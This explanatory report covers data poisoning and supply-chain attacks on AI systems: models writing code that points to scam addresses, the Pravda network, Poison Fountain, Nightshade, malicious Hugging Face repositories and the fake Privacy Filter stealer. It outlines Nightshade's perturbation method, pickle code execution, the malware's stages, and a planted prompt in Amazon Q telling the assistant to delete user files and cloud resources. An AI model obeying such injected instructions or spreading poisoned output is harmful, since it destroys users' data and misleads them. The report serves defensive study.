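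The range from 12.9% to 47.3% is much higher than the audit's 4.24%, but the benchmark used only prompts that had already caused all four earlier models to fail. Only 1.2% of the audit's requests had made all four fail, so the higher rates do not show that models got worse. Chen and colleagues warn that the rates measure vulnerability under a stress test, not how often ordinary requests go wrong.

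A repeat test of GPT-4o shows how much the selection of prompts matters. Its rate on the benchmark was 100% because the benchmark only included prompts to which it had given a malicious answer. When the researchers ran the prompts again in November 2025, about two months after the main evaluation, the rate was 50.04%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance probably explains some of the drop too, because a prompt could qualify after a single malicious answer from each model, and hosted models do not always repeat an answer exactly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 2025 models with this 50%, and the worst of them did only slightly better.

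GPT-4o's rate of malicious code stayed at about 50% when the group told it to break the task into parts or first showed it two examples of harmless code. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models, wrote malicious code for 34.9% to 41.6% of the prompts. The smallest had the lowest rate, but it may have been less capable, since it also wrote shorter programs with fewer addresses.

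### Does a scam address prove poisoning?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training datasets on a large scale. Their main evidence is that models from different companies produced many of the same malicious domains, including 2,029 that all four models in the first audit produced. They argue that each company must have collected these domains from the same public internet.

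A simpler explanation for some of this overlap is that different models can produce the same address independently. Suppose a developer asks for code that uses the API of a payment company called Odilepay. Even if that name never appeared in its training data, a model can form a likely address from "api", the company's name and a common ending. Other models would produce the same address. If a fraudster owns that domain, the detectors will flag every program that contains it, even though the site was not in any model's training data.

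The one example that Chen and colleagues trace from start to finish fits this explanation. The seed page belonged to a service for disguising the origin of Bitcoin payments, and the prompt asked for a script that used the service's API. They counted the prompt among those with no scam reference because it did not include the seed page's address. But the service's name was written like a web address, and all four models used it as the address in their code. Six of the seven newer models did the same, while GPT-5 refused. One of the six, Grok Code Fast 1, marked the address as "Assumed" in a comment and included a note to check it against the documentation.

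Other prompts may work in a similar way. All seven benchmark prompts shown in Chen and colleagues' conference slides name a particular service or site. The four models had 2,029 malicious domains in common but only 1,119 full addresses, even though one domain can have many addresses. GPT-4o produced 4,713 addresses that no other model did. This pattern would be expected if the models took the domain from the name in the prompt and made up the rest, but also if they remembered only the domain.

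Netcraft researchers asked models in the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. A criminal could register one of the unclaimed domains and wait for users whom a chatbot sends there. In that attack, the model gives the wrong address before the scam site exists, so the site cannot have caused the mistake through training.

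Some of the addresses probably came from training data. When the prompts named no known scam address, the models produced malicious addresses on 1,853 domains, 748 of which were already in the two seed lists. Scam sites with many pages and links are likely to be in a large crawl. To distinguish memorized addresses from guessed ones, researchers could ask models for code that uses invented services and measure how often they make up an address from the service's name. They could also check the domains' registration dates and the training data of open models.

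Even a memorised address would not show that its owner meant to poison a model. Scammers have put fake documentation and shops online for years to deceive people and rank well in search engines, and crawlers collect those pages whatever their owners intended. The model might also have learned the address from a victim's complaint or a news report. MetaMask's list of scam sites is a public GitHub repository, so training data could have included the address as part of a warning, and the model could later have reproduced it without the warning.

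Rashid argues that the fake accounts were built so that AI training pipelines would index them. Their biographies and coding histories would also have reassured human developers, and at least five people copied the code. Chen and colleagues think the operators wanted to reach both people and AI systems. The published evidence includes no admission by the operators and no material that would be useful only for reaching AI systems.

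### What could have stopped the code

Chen and colleagues tested several guardrails, which are separate programs or models that inspect a language model's inputs and outputs. They gave NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails a written policy with an extra category for scam APIs and websites. It blocked none of the 1,377 prompts and flagged only eight of the roughly 3,400 malicious programs that the seven newer models wrote. It classified all eight as criminal planning rather than under the added scam category. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the programs. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, did best but flagged only 8.4%.

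These tools mostly look for harmful subjects and intentions in text. A program that sends a payment request to a scam site can be identical to a legitimate one except for the address, and the code may not show who owns that address.

A model with web search can look up the address. The group gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, and to return a warning instead of the code if they were not. The malicious rate fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. GPT-4o returned a warning for 208 of the prompts but still returned malicious code for 405. Sometimes the search found nothing about the address, or found pages that did not clearly identify it as a scam. In other cases the search results contained the evidence, but the model did not act on it. Search can therefore reduce the risk, although it probably also brought the fraudulent API into the trader's conversation.

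Chen and colleagues recommend that AI companies check every address in generated code against databases of malicious sites before the user sees the code. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no major model that did this. Such a filter would score nearly perfectly on their benchmark if it used the same three detectors, because the benchmark's labels came from those detectors, but it would do worse against new scams. During the audit, they found 62 active scam domains missing from MetaMask's list, which MetaMask has since added. A list might also have missed SolanaApis, which was only two months old when the trader used it. A tool that warned about any program sending a private key over the network could have caught the theft even if the address was on no list.

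The 2026 conference slides cover the same seven models, so these rates describe the models of 2025 and may not hold for their successors. However, AI-written code has continued to bring theft tools into real projects. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported in 2026 that a coding agent had added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project, in a change co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The package, disguised as a data validation tool, stole secrets that gave access to users' wallets. ReversingLabs linked the campaign to a North Korean group that tries to deceive automated coding assistants. A filter that checked only web addresses could easily have missed this attack, because the project loaded the malicious code as a package.

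## Content published for AI crawlers: the Pravda network, Poison Fountain and Nightshade

The operators of SolanaApis never said whether they were writing for people or for machines. Artists who alter their pictures with a program called Nightshade intend to affect AI models, as do the activists behind Poison Fountain, a project that offers faulty code to web crawlers. Researchers suspect that the Pravda network has the same aim. It is a group of pro-Russian news sites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few readers.

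### A news network with few readers

The Pravda network copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers onto websites that look like independent news outlets. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

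NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages by early 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, found that the sites published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and estimated from this a total of at least 3.6 million a year. Few people read the sites. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

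The American Sunlight Project suggested that the Pravda network was intended for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda, but NewsGuard said it had "confirmed" that the network was targeting AI models rather than human readers. NewsGuard's best evidence, apart from the tiny readership, was a talk in Moscow in January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, who said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan is known for his own fake news sites, and NewsGuard does not say that he runs Pravda. His talk shows that Russian propagandists had thought of the tactic, but it does not establish the motive of the people who run the network, who may simply have wanted to rank well in search engines.

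*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites as sources. These citations can bring claims from RT or Sputnik, another state outlet, into Wikipedia despite the restrictions on citing those outlets directly. They can also put the claims into training datasets, because most developers train on Wikipedia. The contributors may have had no connection to the network, since anyone looking for a source could have found one of its articles. The citations were ordinary and lasting, unlike the timed edits to Wikipedia described in a later section.

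### Two tests, two very different rates

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers, debunked it in about half, and gave no real answer in the rest. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

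Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) soon ran their own test and published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots on 22 April 2025. They used each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because chatbots vary their answers and may adapt them to the user's location.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
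|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three ways) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Much of the gap between 33.6% and 5% probably comes from the prompts. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for it, and some included instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims, and wrote five about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They worded the Truth Social question neutrally, as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda in the answers. The chatbots may also have been able to find better pages by then, because NewsGuard's debunking of the claim had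 been online for weeks.

NewsGuard also scored answers differently, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accused NewsGuard of lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. This criticism looks overstated, because NewsGuard's published rules class answers that flag a claim as disinformation under "debunk". However, the scoring is hard to check because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

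The two tests' results are closer on how often chatbots link to Pravda, though in the smaller test the rate varied widely between products. Nearly all of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which gave only a quarter of all answers in that test. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports, which could make an invented story look like a real dispute.

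#### Does a gap in the news explain the links?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. They point out that 20 of the 34 links came from the five prompts about obscure details and 14 from the NewsGuard prompts, which they also consider very specific. The prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, links would have appeared for all kinds of prompt.

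The pattern supports data voids as the mechanism but is weaker evidence on whether anyone was trying to manipulate the chatbots. A network that publishes some 10,000 articles a day would reach the top of search results first on topics that nobody else had covered, whatever its operators intended. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda translates everything. This is a reasonable argument about strategy, but publishing everything is also an easy way to fill gaps without having to look for them. Other researchers treat data voids and deliberate manipulation as compatible explanations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. An article in Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors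 to laundered stories that end up in search results and others to deliberate grooming.

Alyukov and colleagues also warn that exaggerating the network's success could help it, because Kremlin campaigns often inflate their influence to justify their budgets. Some of the alarm was exaggerated. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots in its test cited only 92. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) reports a small retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, including the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers.

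Both main tests used chatbots that could search the web, and a link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it by searching. The tests therefore measured manipulated retrieval and provide almost no evidence about training. Neither test identified a user who had acted on a false answer.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the best evidence that Pravda's articles could enter training data. It reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers, which made the articles easy to collect. Ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps, so this does not show that the operators were targeting AI.

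Even if all forty thousand pages had been in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of its pages. Their share would be much higher among pages on a subject that few other sites cover. DFRLab concludes that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this. The most suitable model it could find was the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without post-training, whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

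DFRLab instead used older propaganda, giving the model the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the model reproduced none of those that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Text from a Chinese network called Glassbridge is mostly missing from the archive because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

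The RT result shows that propaganda can pass a large developer's filters and stay in a model's weights, but not that the model treats the article as true or would repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question about Ukraine. RT has millions of human readers, so there is no reason to think it wrote the article for crawlers.

Pravda's influence would be hard to isolate even in a newer model, because the network publishes nothing original. A model that repeated one of its claims with search switched off might have learned the claim from RT. Researchers would need to find wording that exists only in Pravda's translations, or train two models that differed only in whether their data included the network. The copying also limits how much filters can help. DFRLab recommends that developers remove such sites before training, and smaller developers are the least likely to do so. But the network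 keeps adding domains, as NewsGuard points out, and removing them all would still leave the original articles.

### Poison Fountain

When the anonymous organisers of Poison Fountain launched the project in January 2026, they wrote on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism, citing the technology publication *The Register*, reports that the members work for major US AI companies. That information comes from an anonymous source who, according to *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, an article on the Croatian news site 24sata, claimed to work for one of them. Nobody has publicly confirmed the members' employment.

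Site owners take part by adding hidden links to their pages. A crawler that follows one receives code from what the organisers call a practically endless stream of poisoned training data. The code looks normal but contains logic errors and other bugs. For example, a script for converting cups to grams might run without an error message but give the wrong weight for quantities under one cup. A model that learned from enough of this code might write worse programs in general, which would make this availability poisoning.

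No one has published evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse, or that its code has entered a training set. When the project launched, Futurism noted that it was unclear how many sites would join and how easily AI companies could filter out the material. Public code already contains plenty of bugs, and models learn to program from it anyway. The organisers argue that a fairly small amount of poison is enough, and activists often cite an experiment in which 250 documents were sufficient. But that experiment (described in a later section) planted a backdoor, which is a much narrower change than making a model worse at programming. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claimed that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had absorbed text for bypassing safeguards from a public GitHub repository, but Figueroa and Pliny inferred this from the model's answers, and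 nobody outside the company could inspect its training data.

#### False posts on Reddit

Another group of activists has had a visible effect, though apparently through search. Members of the Reddit community r/poisonai post false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite is that the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, died of rabies. In June 2026, an AI-generated answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo said that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the coordinated posts and a model that made false connections between its sources. By August the community had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

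This case is relevant to the dispute over Pravda because the activists deliberately filled a data void. Newspapers do not normally report that a vice-president is free of rabies, so a search on the subject would have found little except the activists' posts.

#### The case for sabotage, and who would pay for it

Poison Fountain's organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and prominent critic of the industry, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They think regulation cannot stop a technology already available worldwide, and the anonymous source told *The Register* that "what's left is weapons."

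Many site owners have the more practical complaint that AI crawlers can slow down or crash a site by requesting too many pages. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that answers crawlers with generated nonsense, in the hope that scraping will no longer be worth the money. The owner succeeds if a developer recognises the nonsense and stops crawling the site, even if no model is damaged, whereas Poison Fountain works only if the developer doesn't notice the poisoned data.

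The main objection is that the damage would fall on other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns about systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which may rely on narrower datasets and weaker checks than the big commercial models. 24sata argues more broadly that poisoning harms everyone who relies on search, summaries and automation. If a model learned bugs from poisoned code, for example, they would end up in software whose users had no part in the dispute and might not know that AI had written it.

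The organisers could reply that these harms are small compared with the threat they see, but that reply depends on the project slowing the leading companies, which are the best at filtering data. Small laboratories and university groups that train on public crawls would be easier to damage. Both the harms and the benefit remain hypothetical, because neither can happen until a model learns from the material.

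### How Nightshade changes a picture

Nightshade targets text-to-image models and has much stronger experimental support. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed it for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, present it as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to collect images. Glaze, an earlier tool, makes it harder to fine-tune a model on one artist's pictures and copy the style, while Nightshade is meant to damage the base model for all its users.

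An image generator learns from pictures with captions. In most current models, a component called a feature extractor first turns each picture into a shorter set of numbers, its features, and the model learns to connect these with the caption. Nightshade exploits the fact that two pictures can look almost the same to a person but have quite different features.

Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs. The program starts with a real photograph of a dog, *x*, and uses an existing image generator to make a typical picture of a cat, *a*. Using a feature extractor *F*, it then looks for a small change *δ* to the photograph that brings its features, *F*(*x* + *δ*), as close as possible to those of the cat picture, *F*(*a*), while keeping the visible difference below a fixed limit. This took about 94 seconds per picture on the researchers' hardware.

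The altered image still looks like a dog and its caption correctly mentions one, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. But the model gets the features of a cat paired with the word "dog". After training on enough of these images, it starts to draw cats when prompted for dogs.

Putting the wrong captions on pictures of cats also works, but it took 500 to 1,000 pictures in the group's experiments, and software that compares pictures with captions found most of them. Nightshade needed about 100. With 50 altered pictures, the poisoned models drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 they did so more than 84% of the time. The damage also spread to related words. A model poisoned on "dog" had trouble with "puppy" and "husky" too, so users could not avoid the problem by choosing a synonym.

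The figure of 100 pictures comes from tests that used far less data than commercial developers do. The group trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pictures each. When the group added more clean pictures of a concept, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean ones. LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, has roughly 620,000 that relate to dragons. At 2%, an attack on "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on that dataset would need over 12,000 altered pictures. Users of a popular tool could produce that many, but only if many artists chose the same concept and their pictures reached the same dataset.

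The group also reported that attacks on 250 concepts, with 100 altered pictures each, ruined a model's output even for unrelated requests. If the update again used 100,000 clean pictures, the 25,000 altered ones made up a fifth of the data, a far larger share than artists could expect to achieve in a large commercial dataset.

The researchers released Nightshade as a free app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had more than 8.8 million downloads, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Download counts do not measure how many altered pictures are online or in training data. The published results come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves.

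### Detecting and removing the alteration

Shan and colleagues tested several defences. One removed pictures that were unusually hard for a clean model to learn from, another removed those that did not seem to match their captions, and a third replaced all the captions with machine-written ones. Each lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

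*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Because anyone can download Nightshade, the researchers could alter as many pictures as they liked, compare them with the originals, and train a neural network to reproduce only the alteration. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the alterations are more regular than the pictures they are hidden in, so a network can learn their typical patterns. If the program finds enough of such a pattern in a new picture, it flags the picture and subtracts the pattern.

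LightShed's ability to remove Nightshade's changes from a picture matters more to artists than its ability to detect them. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would still be useful if developers learned to detect it, because developers would then leave the altered pictures out of training, as many artists want. But developers who can remove the changes have no need to leave the pictures out. Hanna Foerster, who led the LightShed work, said in a University of Cambridge announcement that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training without their consent.

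Removing such alterations may no longer require a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with simple instructions such as "Denoise the image". This removed six kinds of protection and worked better than LightShed against Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. They did not test Nightshade, so the result only suggests that it would fail too. For two of the protection schemes, they also tried to design alterations that would survive their method, but failed both times.

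Newer designs may stay effective longer, but they can protect only pictures that artists have not yet posted. Anyone who saved an altered picture in 2024 can use a tool from 2026 to remove the alteration.

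## Malicious repositories that attack whoever loads them

A malicious repository can do damage as soon as someone loads it, whereas an altered picture or a false news article cannot affect a model until a developer trains on it. Loading is enough because many of the files developers use to share models and datasets can run code. That code can also lead to data poisoning, because an attacker who uses it to steal a dataset maintainer's password can change what other people train on.

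Much of the research concerns Hugging Face, the best-known public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.1 million models there, with thousands more added every day, which is too many for anyone to review by hand.

### How loading a file can run code

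To share a trained model, a developer first has to save it as a file, a step called serialization. Python programmers often use a format called pickle. It is the default for weights in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and the loading program carries them out in order. Some of these instructions import a function from a Python library and call it. In a harmless model file, the functions create the tables that hold the weights. An attacker can add a call to a function that runs operating system commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that starts with such a call, which deletes everything on the developer's machine. An attacker who wanted to steal data would choose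 a less noticeable command and leave the rest of the file intact, so that the model loads and works as expected.

Several other common ways of saving a model have the same weakness. In Keras, another library for neural networks, an attacker can hide code in a Lambda layer, which lets developers put their own function inside a model.

Some models also need ordinary Python code alongside their weights. Siddiq and colleagues explain that new designs often contain parts the standard libraries lack, so the model's developers have to supply the code for them. Hugging Face's main library runs this code only if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". The code can then do whatever the user's other programs can do, such as read documents or send files over the internet. The researchers found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.7% of the total. They also read more than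 600 developer discussions, in which many users wrongly assumed that the option only let the library load descriptive information about the model.

Datasets carry similar risks if they contain pickle files or come with a script that downloads and arranges the data.

Finally, a repository can include setup files. The user may run one while following the instructions, or a programming tool may run it when the user opens the project. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, announced a fix for a flaw in the software behind its coding assistant, Amazon Q. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user had clicked to trust the project. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to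 steal a developer's cloud credentials.

### What safer formats and scanners miss

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how to arrange them, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. This prevents pickle-based attacks, but only for people who use the format. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created over the past year and found that pickle-based models were still common.

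The move to safetensors created its own risk. Hugging Face runs a service that converts older models to this format, and a bot proposes the converted file to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot. An attacker could have posed as this trusted bot to propose altered files to other repositories.

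Safetensors also does not protect against custom code or setup files in the same repository, and it does not restrict the values of the weights. A backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers, so they can be stored in a safetensors file and loaded without any warning.

Users who need pickle can load pickle files in a restricted mode that allows only a fixed list of safe operations, which PyTorch offers as an option. *DITTO* reports that restricted loaders often refuse harmless models too. A developer on a deadline may well respond by turning the restriction off.

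Scanners are more convenient because they inspect files without changing how users load them. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. The platform also runs a scanner for pickle files, a search for leaked passwords, and tools from two outside security companies. Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-sharing platforms and found comprehensive automated scanning only at Hugging Face. But they note that the scans look for known patterns, so new attacks can get through.

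The scanners check serialized models more than the code around them. When the group ran four of these tools on the repositories with custom code, the tools flagged nothing in the Python files that run during loading. The files may have been clean, or the tools may have been checking the wrong files. General-purpose code checkers did flag problems, but mostly careless programming. A search for malware signatures matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than four-fifths of the matches were to a signature for a 3D graphics format. The study therefore shows how many repositories could run hostile code but provides little evidence about how many do.

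The security firm Trail of Bits built a stricter scanner, which accepts a pickle file only if every function it imports is on a list that people have reviewed. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that in the firm's test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, a rate that would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless files. The firm made the malicious files by inserting code into clean ones, so the test did not include attacks designed to get around the list. *DITTO* has since reported that existing scanners cannot properly follow one of pickle's lesser-known features.

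### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, a Hugging Face account unconnected to OpenAI published an imitation that installed password-stealing software. The AI security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on 7 May, and its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what happened to people who followed the repository's instructions.

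The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was that they instructed users to download the whole repository and run a file from it, either a batch script on Windows or a Python script on Linux and Mac.

The infection had six stages, counting the copied page as the first. The Python script first imitated a real model loader, with a dummy model and invented training output. It then called a function that was named as a check for damaged files but actually fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. In the third stage, the script ran this command in a hidden window. The command downloaded a second script from a domain that posed as a blockchain service. The second script asked for administrator rights, downloaded the final program and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it.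 It created a scheduled task, disguised as an update for Microsoft's browser, to launch the program with full privileges, then deleted the task seconds later.

The final program collected passwords and cookies saved in browsers, as well as Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys programmers use to log in to other machines. It also took screenshots and checked for signs that a security researcher was watching it. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account where the victim is already logged in, without a password or a second login code. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. On Linux and Mac, the hidden command failed without an error message, so those users were safe from this version.

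Safetensors could not have prevented the infection, because the victims ran the code themselves. Detecting the attack by scanning the repository would also have been difficult, because the password stealer was never in it and the attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository. A scanner would have had to flag the loader for downloading and running hidden commands, which a model loader has no good reason to do.

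#### How it reached first place

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The operators of SolanaApis had also used fake accounts, on GitHub, but gave them invented biographies and coding histories. Here a few hundred empty accounts seem to have been enough, perhaps because a ranking algorithm counts likes regardless of what is in the accounts' profiles.

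The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. If software generated most of the downloads, nobody ran the files from those downloads. Anyone who downloaded the files on a Mac also lost nothing. HiddenLayer does not report how many computers the program infected or identify anyone who lost money. However, first place in the list would have brought in real visitors, some of whom probably followed the instructions.

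Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April. The repositories were named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the domains had served a program that connected to a server seen in an attack on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer suggests that the campaigns may belong to a wider operation against open-source software, but shared infrastructure does not prove a common owner.

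HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which confirmed that it broke the platform's rules and removed it.

### The planted prompt in Amazon Q

The fake Privacy Filter depended on users trusting a stranger's repository. In July 2025, a hacker reached users through one of Amazon's own repositories.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon publishes the extension's code on GitHub, where anybody can propose a change by submitting a pull request. Programmers had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, according to Red Hot Cyber. The outlet's timeline starts in late June, when an ordinary account submitted a pull request.

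404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports the hacker's claim that this request was all it took. Amazon used an automated service called CodeBuild to turn the source code into a finished program. CodeBuild needed an access token, a kind of password, for the GitHub repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the token had broader permissions than it should have had. A companion bulletin from AWS (2025) adds that code in an outsider's pull request could run during an automatic build and copy the token from the computer's memory. With the token, the hacker could write to the repository directly, even if Amazon's staff never accepted the pull request.

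The hacker added the malicious code on 13 July. Four days later, Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0 and sent it to users.

The code contained a prompt instructing the AI assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state by deleting the user's files, and to delete the user's resources in Amazon's cloud. This was prompt injection through a compromised repository, not data poisoning. A coding assistant can run commands, so the prompt alone might have destroyed data.

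#### Why it failed

AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from executing, so it made no changes to customers' systems. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code did execute on users' machines but a typing mistake kept it from working. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as executing, since a program can start and then stop when it reaches an error. Neither reports any deleted files.

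According to SC Media, the hacker offered a third explanation, claimed that the code was deliberately defective, and said it was meant to test whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security. This can't be verified from the code, because a deliberate error looks the same as an accidental one. Even without the error, the model might have refused such a drastic instruction.

Amazon revoked and replaced the token, removed the malicious code, and released version 1.85.0. It withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to stop using existing copies, which still contained the code. AWS also added protection to CodeBuild against reading the computer's memory. But it warned that code running in a build can reach anything else in the same environment, and strongly advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically.

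### From stolen passwords to poisoned datasets

Suppose the maintainer of an open dataset of a million recipes wants to remove the contributors' names. He downloads the fake Privacy Filter and follows the instructions, and an attacker steals the browser cookies that keep him logged in to Hugging Face. The attacker uses them to publish a new version of the dataset, with 200 recipes changed to say that borscht takes cinnamon. Anyone who downloads the latest version to train a model gets the poisoned recipes.

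This would put an attacker in a better position than owning a website, because the altered recipes arrive in a dataset that people have already chosen to use. The attacker could also distribute the changes in whatever way suited the attack. Developers who had pinned their software to an earlier version of the dataset would be safe until they switched to a newer one.

For years, attackers have had opportunities to tamper with public repositories, sometimes without needing malware. In late 2023, the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for access tokens that developers had accidentally published. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that the company found 1,681 valid tokens belonging to users at 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of these, 655 allowed the holder to change files, according to SecurityWeek. The Decoder reports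 that the tokens gave Lasso write access to 14 datasets and full access to the repositories of widely used models such as Llama. A criminal who found the tokens first could have altered any of these datasets or repositories.

In January 2026, AWS disclosed that researchers at Wiz had found a mistake in the filters that controlled whose changes CodeBuild would build. The mistake could have let an outsider take control of four AWS repositories on GitHub, including the open-data registry, a catalogue of public datasets. The catalogue does not contain the data itself, but an attacker who controlled it might have been able to send users to an altered copy of a dataset. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) states that the researchers introduced no inappropriate code and that, judging by the logs, nobody else had used the flaw.

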